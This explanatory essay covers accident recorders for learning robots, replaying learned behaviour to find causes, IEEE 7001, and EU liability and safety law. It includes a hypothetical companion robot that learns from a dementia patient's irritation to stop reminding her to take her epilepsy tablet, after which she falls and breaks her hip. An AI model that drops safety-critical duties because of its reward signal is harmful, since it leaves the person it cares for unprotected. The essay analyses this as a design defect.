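### What a learning robot adds

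None of these accidents resulted from something a robot had learned. Pepper followed a predefined programme. RoboTIPS (2025), the research project behind these tests, describes another mock investigation in which a virus had changed the behaviour of a girl's toy dog. If a robot learns from its user, investigators could have a complete record of what it sensed and did and still not know why it acted that way.

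Suppose the robot dog that startled a grandmother by creeping out from behind the sofa could have trotted out instead, and that it keeps a predicted laughter score for each action. Like the corridor robot, it uses the action with the higher score nine times in ten and otherwise picks between the two with equal chance. It then moves that action's score halfway towards the laughter it detects. The log for Thursday evening shows the grandmother nearby, a command to creep out, and motor movements that matched it. How investigators interpret this depends on which scores they have.

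| Scores available | Creeping | Trotting | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Learned habit or coin toss, impossible to say |
| Read from the dog on Friday | 0.35 | 0.40 | Trotting was the favourite, so creeping was a coin toss |
| Saved just before the fall | 0.70 | 0.40 | Creeping was the favourite, so it was probably a learned habit |

The Friday reading is misleading because the dog learned from the accident. Nobody laughed when the grandmother fell, so the score for creeping halved. The remedy also depends on the cause. If the dog crept at random, the makers should stop it experimenting near people who might fall, but if creeping was a habit, they should change what it learns from laughter.

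Even the saved scores leave a little doubt, since about one in 19 of the dog's creeping choices would come from a coin toss when creeping was the favourite anyway. To settle the matter, the recorder needs to store:

- the learned values as they stood before each action
- the feedback that changed them, including the score the robot gave it
- each random choice made in exploration
- the versions of the software and reward function in use

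The draft standard has no dedicated field for any of these. Its optional version field can hold a model number, such as "4" for a fourth-generation NAO. Makers may define up to 99 fields of their own, which could hold everything on the list, but investigators would need the maker's help to interpret them.

Overwriting old records is also a bigger problem for a learning robot. If the dog's recorder kept only the last 24 hours, like the one in Rose's story, it would have lost its record of Monday's laughter by Thursday. Makers should keep the feedback and learned values separately, for as long as they might affect what the robot does.

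### Replaying the accident without one interaction

With such a log, investigators can apply the why-because test to learning. They run a copy of the dog's software from its earlier scores, leave out one past interaction, and see what the copy does on Thursday. Before doing this, they should run the copy with nothing left out. If it doesn't repeat the dog's recorded choices, the log is incomplete or the software is the wrong version. This check would have been useful for Mini, the activity robot, because some of its published values don't fit its stated learning rate.

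Suppose the dog's scores before Monday were 0.2 for creeping and 0.4 for trotting. On Monday, a coin toss made it creep out, and the child laughed so hard that the dog scored it 1. It crept out again on Tuesday and Wednesday, and scored those 0.6 and 0.8. This table shows the score for creeping after each evening, with two ways of leaving Monday out.

| | As it happened | Without Monday, later laughs kept | Without Monday, dog chooses again |
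|---|---|---|---|
| After Monday | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After Tuesday | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After Wednesday | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Thursday's choice | Creep | Creep | Trot |

Without Monday, the dog would have trotted out on Tuesday, and the child would have had no creeping to laugh at. The last column allows for this, so it is a better test than keeping the later laughs, which makes Monday seem not to matter. It relies on a guess that she would have liked trotting about as much as before, because the log can't show how she would have reacted. If she had ignored it, the dog might have gone back to creeping by Thursday.

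Investigators can also miss a cause if they leave out only one interaction at a time. If they remove any single evening and keep the other laughs, the dog still creeps out on Thursday. If they remove both Monday and Wednesday, the two actions tie at 0.4, and if they remove all three evenings, the dog trots. Investigators should therefore test groups of interactions, and also try changing the design. If a copy that gave no reward for laughter after a surprise never developed the habit, the makers would learn more from that than from finding that a child laughed on Monday.

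### Why large networks are harder to replay

The dog has two scores and one short rule, but Marta's companion robot runs on a language model. Suppose the robot tells her to fetch the blue cup from the top shelf herself, and she falls. Investigators can test whether the memory "Marta likes to do things herself" affected what the robot said by asking it the same question many times with the memory and many times without it.

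Investigators need the model that the robot was using at the time of the fall, but the company may have replaced it remotely since then. The robot's recorder can store the model's version, the full prompt and the reply, but only the supplier can keep the old model available.

The hardest case is a model that the company has trained on its customers' conversations. To find out whether one conversation mattered, investigators would have to train the model again without it, which could be very expensive. Training also has random elements, so two runs on the same data can give different models, and the effect of one conversation could easily be smaller than the difference between them.

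### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

A recorder that stores pictures and sound in someone's home threatens the privacy of the people who live there and of their visitors. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, which discusses the 2017 proposal, says that research is still needed on what to record, how often, for how long, and how to keep it private.

To protect privacy, the robot dog could keep its laughter scores for months but delete the sound after a few days. Once the sound was deleted, though, nobody could check whether the dog had mistaken a scream for a laugh. Encrypting the log and opening it only after an accident would also help protect privacy. But a learning robot's log can't avoid personal data altogether, because what the robot learned about the person is part of the evidence.

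Storage is less of a problem. The draft standard's example image takes up 307,200 bytes, and the format doubles this by writing images as text. One image every ten seconds comes to about 5.3 gigabytes a day, so a 256-gigabyte memory card would hold roughly seven weeks of images. Saving Tega's 120 learned values for each of the 423 or so sentences it told a child would take only about 0.4 megabytes. A large language model can take up many gigabytes, but if it changes only when the company updates it, the recorder only has to store the version number.

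Makers may also object that learned values and software reveal trade secrets. Investigators could agree to keep them confidential, or the maker could run the replays under supervision. The second option requires more trust in the maker, and the draft standard offers little protection against tampering. Its checksum can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match. Makers could regularly deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the log with an outside body, which would make later changes detectable.

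Companies may also resist because the log could be used against them. In aviation, investigators keep safety investigations separate from attempts to assign blame, so that people speak openly. Yet Winfield and Jirotka also want the recorder to help establish responsibility. If the robot dog injured a child, the family would probably want the dog made safer and want to know who was at fault, but a rule that reserved the log for safety work would help only with making the dog safer.

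### IEEE 7001 and the question of adoption

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has published a standard on transparency, IEEE 7001-2021, that covers robots and other autonomous systems. It sets separate levels for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other expert advisers. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the levels for accident investigators in the draft version:

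| Level | What the robot needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records and plays back the situation around it |
| 2 | A dated log of sensor readings, commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Level 4 comes closest to what a learning robot needs, but it isn't enough. The dog's log could correctly give "creeping had the highest score" as the reason but omit how creeping got that score. The draft does take learning into account. In its example of a hospital cleaning robot, level 3 is sufficient partly because the robot won't learn.

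A robot can also comply with the draft without a recorder. It needs to reach level 1 for only one group, and level 1 for users requires just a manual. Winfield, Booth and colleagues say that a bare claim of compliance would therefore be misleading, and that makers should report the level for each group.

UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* goes beyond voluntary standards and proposes that the law should require a recorder in every robot. Outside the project, the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) includes the recorder among its recommended designs, and a UK parliamentary group discussed the draft standard at a roundtable, according to the Responsible Technology Institute. The researchers have built recorders for two small robots, e-puck and MiRo, and the company Tribonix let them fit one to its exoskeleton for the warehouse test. None of these trials and recommendations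 put a recorder into a robot on sale or obliged a maker to include one. Legal duties to keep logs and disclose evidence may give makers a stronger reason to include one.

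## EU liability law for products that keep learning

In the European Union, someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, extends this right to software and takes account of products that keep learning after they are sold. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a cut-off that the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from 9 December. Older products stay under a directive from 1985.

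A directive takes effect through national laws, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August 2026. Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. If a country misses the deadline, injured people generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

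### Who is liable, and for what

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. The directive's recitals explain its articles but don't create rules. According to recital 13, software includes AI systems, whether they run on the device or in the cloud, but information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. The directive also covers digital services, such as a voice assistant, that a product needs for one of its functions. A companion robot's language model should therefore be covered even if it runs on a supplier's servers.

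Under Article 8, the robot's manufacturer is liable, including for harm from defective components that it built in or allowed others to add. The maker of a defective component is liable too. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from its importer or authorised representative. A shop is liable only if no such company in the EU can be identified and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

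A family can claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then try to recover part of it from the others. This helps with the problem of many hands, because the family doesn't have to work out how to divide the blame. It helps less if the companies have closed, as Moxie's maker did. EU countries may set up funds for such victims, but they don't have to.

Article 6 covers only death, personal injury, damage to property other than the product itself, and loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Invasion of privacy and discrimination do not count by themselves. An owner would have no claim if her robot gradually changed her taste in music, or if it made her lonelier without making her ill.

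### When a learning product is defective

A product is defective under Article 7 if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the needs of the intended users, foreseeable use, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.

Recital 32 goes further and states that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Under this recital, the makers of Matthias's robot dog couldn't avoid liability by saying they hadn't predicted the gallop.

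Read literally, the recital would make companies liable for almost any unexpected behaviour that causes harm. Article 7 is narrower, because a product's ability to learn is only one of the circumstances a court considers when deciding how much safety people could expect. A robot dog that learns to run into children clearly falls short of that standard. It is less clear whether one that learns to creep out from behind the sofa does. Courts will have to decide how much weight to give the recital.

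According to recital 31, a company also can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a warning in the manual that the robot may behave unexpectedly would not be enough.

### Getting and using the evidence

An injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. This is hard when the company has most of the evidence, so Article 9 lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form. For a learning robot, that could mean a readable history of its scores instead of a memory dump.

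Article 10 then tells courts to presume certain things, unless the company proves otherwise:

- The product was defective if the company failed to disclose evidence as required, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The defect caused the harm if the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect.
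- The product was defective, or the defect caused the harm, or both, if proof would be excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the point in question is likely.

The last presumption matters most for opaque robots. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to rely on the presumption. But the directive doesn't define "likely". Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules.

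The disclosure rule also has a weakness, because it covers only evidence that a company has. A company that never recorded what its robot learned has nothing to disclose. Recital 46 supports presuming that a product is defective if it lacks legally required logging, but this doesn't help where no law requires a log.

### The company's defences

Under Article 11, a company can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence would have been very useful to makers of learning robots, since a bad habit learned in someone's home doesn't exist on the day of sale. But the directive removes the defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and recital 50 specifically mentions machine-learning algorithms. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates.

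A company also isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went on sale or while it was under the company's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't use this defence just because its own engineers hadn't read the research. Countries may restrict the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

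### A missed reminder

Vesna is an imaginary woman in Zagreb who has early-stage dementia and epilepsy. In March 2027 her daughter buys her a new companion robot that reminds her every evening to take her epilepsy tablet. Its maker can update it remotely.

The robot keeps one score for reminding her, which starts at 0.8, and one for staying silent, which starts at 0.3. It always chooses the option with the higher score. After each reminder, it moves the score for reminding halfway towards how pleased she seems on a scale from 0 to 1. On Monday she snaps at it, which counts as 0, and the score drops to 0.4. On Tuesday she snaps again, and the score drops to 0.2. From Wednesday the robot stays silent. She forgets Thursday's tablet, has a seizure on Friday morning, falls and breaks her hip.

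She is never annoyed when the robot stays silent, and it can't detect a missed tablet, so nothing in its data would lead it to start reminding her again.

*Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021) examines the risks of personalised robots in dementia care and describes several conditions that make such a failure more likely. Many people with dementia become more agitated late in the day, so evening reminders may get the worst reactions even when they matter most. Most learning methods assume that a person's preferences and abilities stay the same. Software that analyses faces can also be much less accurate for people with dementia than for other older adults.

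When such a robot causes harm, Kubota and colleagues want to avoid what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the blame falls on someone who had little control. They point to an approach in which researchers and developers take responsibility and their organisation assigns specific people to handle ethical problems.

If Vesna's daughter forgot to check the pillbox, Article 13 of the directive doesn't allow the company to pay Vesna less for that reason. Vesna's own fault could reduce the payment, but it would be hard to call her irritation a fault when the company sold the robot for people with dementia.

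#### Was the robot defective?

Vesna has a good case. The company knew who would use the robot and could have foreseen that some of them would find reminders annoying. It could have prevented the robot from learning to drop medicine reminders, much as the makers of a robot dog can cap its speed. It could also have made the robot try reminding her at a different time or in a different tone of voice, or alert her daughter.

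How the company advertised the robot also matters. Under Article 7, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, such as a smoke alarm that doesn't sound in a fire. This would help Vesna more if the company advertised the robot as a medicine reminder than if it advertised a companion that also mentions appointments and tablets.

The company's best reply is that the robot respected Vesna's wishes. Kubota and colleagues describe a woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer who wanted more than ten popsicles a day. Caregivers suggested that a robot could refuse her so that they wouldn't have to. The researchers expect people to want robots to put health first, but still consider how to balance health and autonomy an open question. A robot that nagged Vesna every few minutes until she swallowed a tablet would not be well designed either.

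But Vesna may have been annoyed by the reminders without having decided to stop treatment. The robot never asked her whether she had, and it didn't tell her daughter that the reminders had stopped. The reply would be stronger if Vesna or her daughter had switched the reminders off in the settings.

#### Did the silence cause the injury?

The claim is most likely to fail here. Kubota and colleagues note that reminders can become less effective as dementia progresses, so the company can argue that Vesna might have missed the tablet anyway. People with epilepsy also sometimes have seizures even when they have taken their medicine.

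Suppose, with invented figures, that Vesna takes her tablet on 70 of every 100 evenings with a reminder and on 25 without one. Reminders would prevent 45 of the 75 missed tablets, or 60%. Suppose also that her risk of a seizure the next day is 4% after a missed tablet and 1% after she takes it. Missing the tablet then causes three-quarters of the seizures that follow a missed tablet. If the two figures are independent, the chance that a reminder would have prevented her fall is 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%.

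Each link is more likely than not to hold, but the chance that they all hold is not above 50%. If her dementia were more advanced and reminders worked on only 40 evenings, that chance would be 15%.

The claim could still succeed through the presumptions. If the court finds the robot defective and considers a seizure a typical result of a missed reminder, it has to presume the causal link, and the company would need to rebut it. But under Recital 47, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and there may be none for a new kind of robot. If Vesna relies instead on the presumption for excessive difficulty, a court that takes "likely" to mean more than 50% could find a 45% chance too low.

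#### Evidence and defences

If the company kept the robot's scores, Vesna's lawyers could show the court how two irritable evenings led the robot to stop the reminders. If the company kept nothing, they would have to rely on the daughter's testimony, tests on another robot of the same model, and the presumption for technically complex cases.

Neither defence described above looks promising for the company. It supplied the learning software and could update it, so it can't defend itself by showing that the habit developed after the sale. It would also struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. Kubota and colleagues warned in 2021 that inaccurate personalisation could harm people with dementia, and testing the robot on a simulated user who disliked reminders would have revealed this problem within two evenings.

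#### Claims outside the directive

If a care home had ignored an alert from the robot, Vesna would have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

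### Safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt

Liability law compensates Vesna after her fall. The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act are meant to make such accidents less likely, but many of their rules for learning products don't apply yet.

The Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It would probably cover a mobile care robot, but it excludes many household appliances, so a small tabletop companion might fall outside it. Makers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes through learning, must assess the risks of foreseeable changes after sale, keep the machine within a defined task and movement space, and ensure that people can correct it at any time. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year so that authorities can check compliance.

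A limit on movement could stop a robot dog from galloping if the maker had defined the limit sensibly. It wouldn't help Vesna, whose robot caused harm by failing to act. The regulation also requires learning machines, where relevant, to communicate what they are going to do and why. This will be difficult for robots that run on language models, because their explanations don't reliably show what caused their behaviour.

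Since February 2025, the AI Act has barred companies from selling AI systems that use deceptive techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to age or disability, to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Kubota and colleagues imagine a robot that asks a person with dementia to buy a sponsored meal kit and hand over her credit card number. Selling such a robot might break the ban if the losses were serious enough. The ban would almost certainly not cover a robot that gently steers its owner towards music instead of quizzes.

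Stricter rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These must log events automatically, and their providers generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a system keeps learning after sale, its makers must also reduce the risk of what the act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Vesna's robot had a similar loop, because when it stayed silent it stopped collecting the reactions that might have changed its score.

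A robot can be classed as high-risk because its AI is a safety component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, AI meant only for user assistance or convenience doesn't have a safety function. But AI also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people's health, so a medicine reminder could qualify. A company that wants to avoid these rules has a reason to call its robot a companion, and that label would also weaken Vesna's argument that the product was meant to prevent harm.

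A robot can also be high-risk if it recognises emotions from biometric data, such as a face or tone of voice. The high-risk rules would probably cover Vesna's robot if it detected her annoyance this way, but probably not if it only counted how often she pressed a "stop" button. The AI Act already bans most emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, so a company that sold European schools a tutor like Tega, which read children's emotions from their faces, could be breaking the law.

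### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one of the standards had appeared. As of early December 2026, the timetable is:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 |
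| AI Act: most other rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026, for new products |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also moved most of the high-risk requirements for AI in machinery out of the AI Act. The European Commission has to add equivalent requirements, including those on logging, to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, describes the regulation as the main framework for AI with a safety function in machines.

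These delays also affect liability. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect, but Vesna couldn't rely on the AI Act's logging rules for that presumption if her accident happened in 2027. Under the European Union's amendment, a company that sells the first unit of a model before the high-risk rules apply can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. It is unclear whether learning could count as such a change.

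### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive, and product liability there is mostly state law. In many states, a person claiming a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Vesna could do this fairly easily by describing a robot that can't learn to drop medicine reminders. She would have to prove causation without the directive's presumption for technically complex cases, but American courts generally give claimants broad access to a company's documents.

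Whether software is a product is also less settled in the United States. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A claim about a robot that stopped giving reminders because of its learning rule would fit the design category better than a claim about one that gave bad medical advice.
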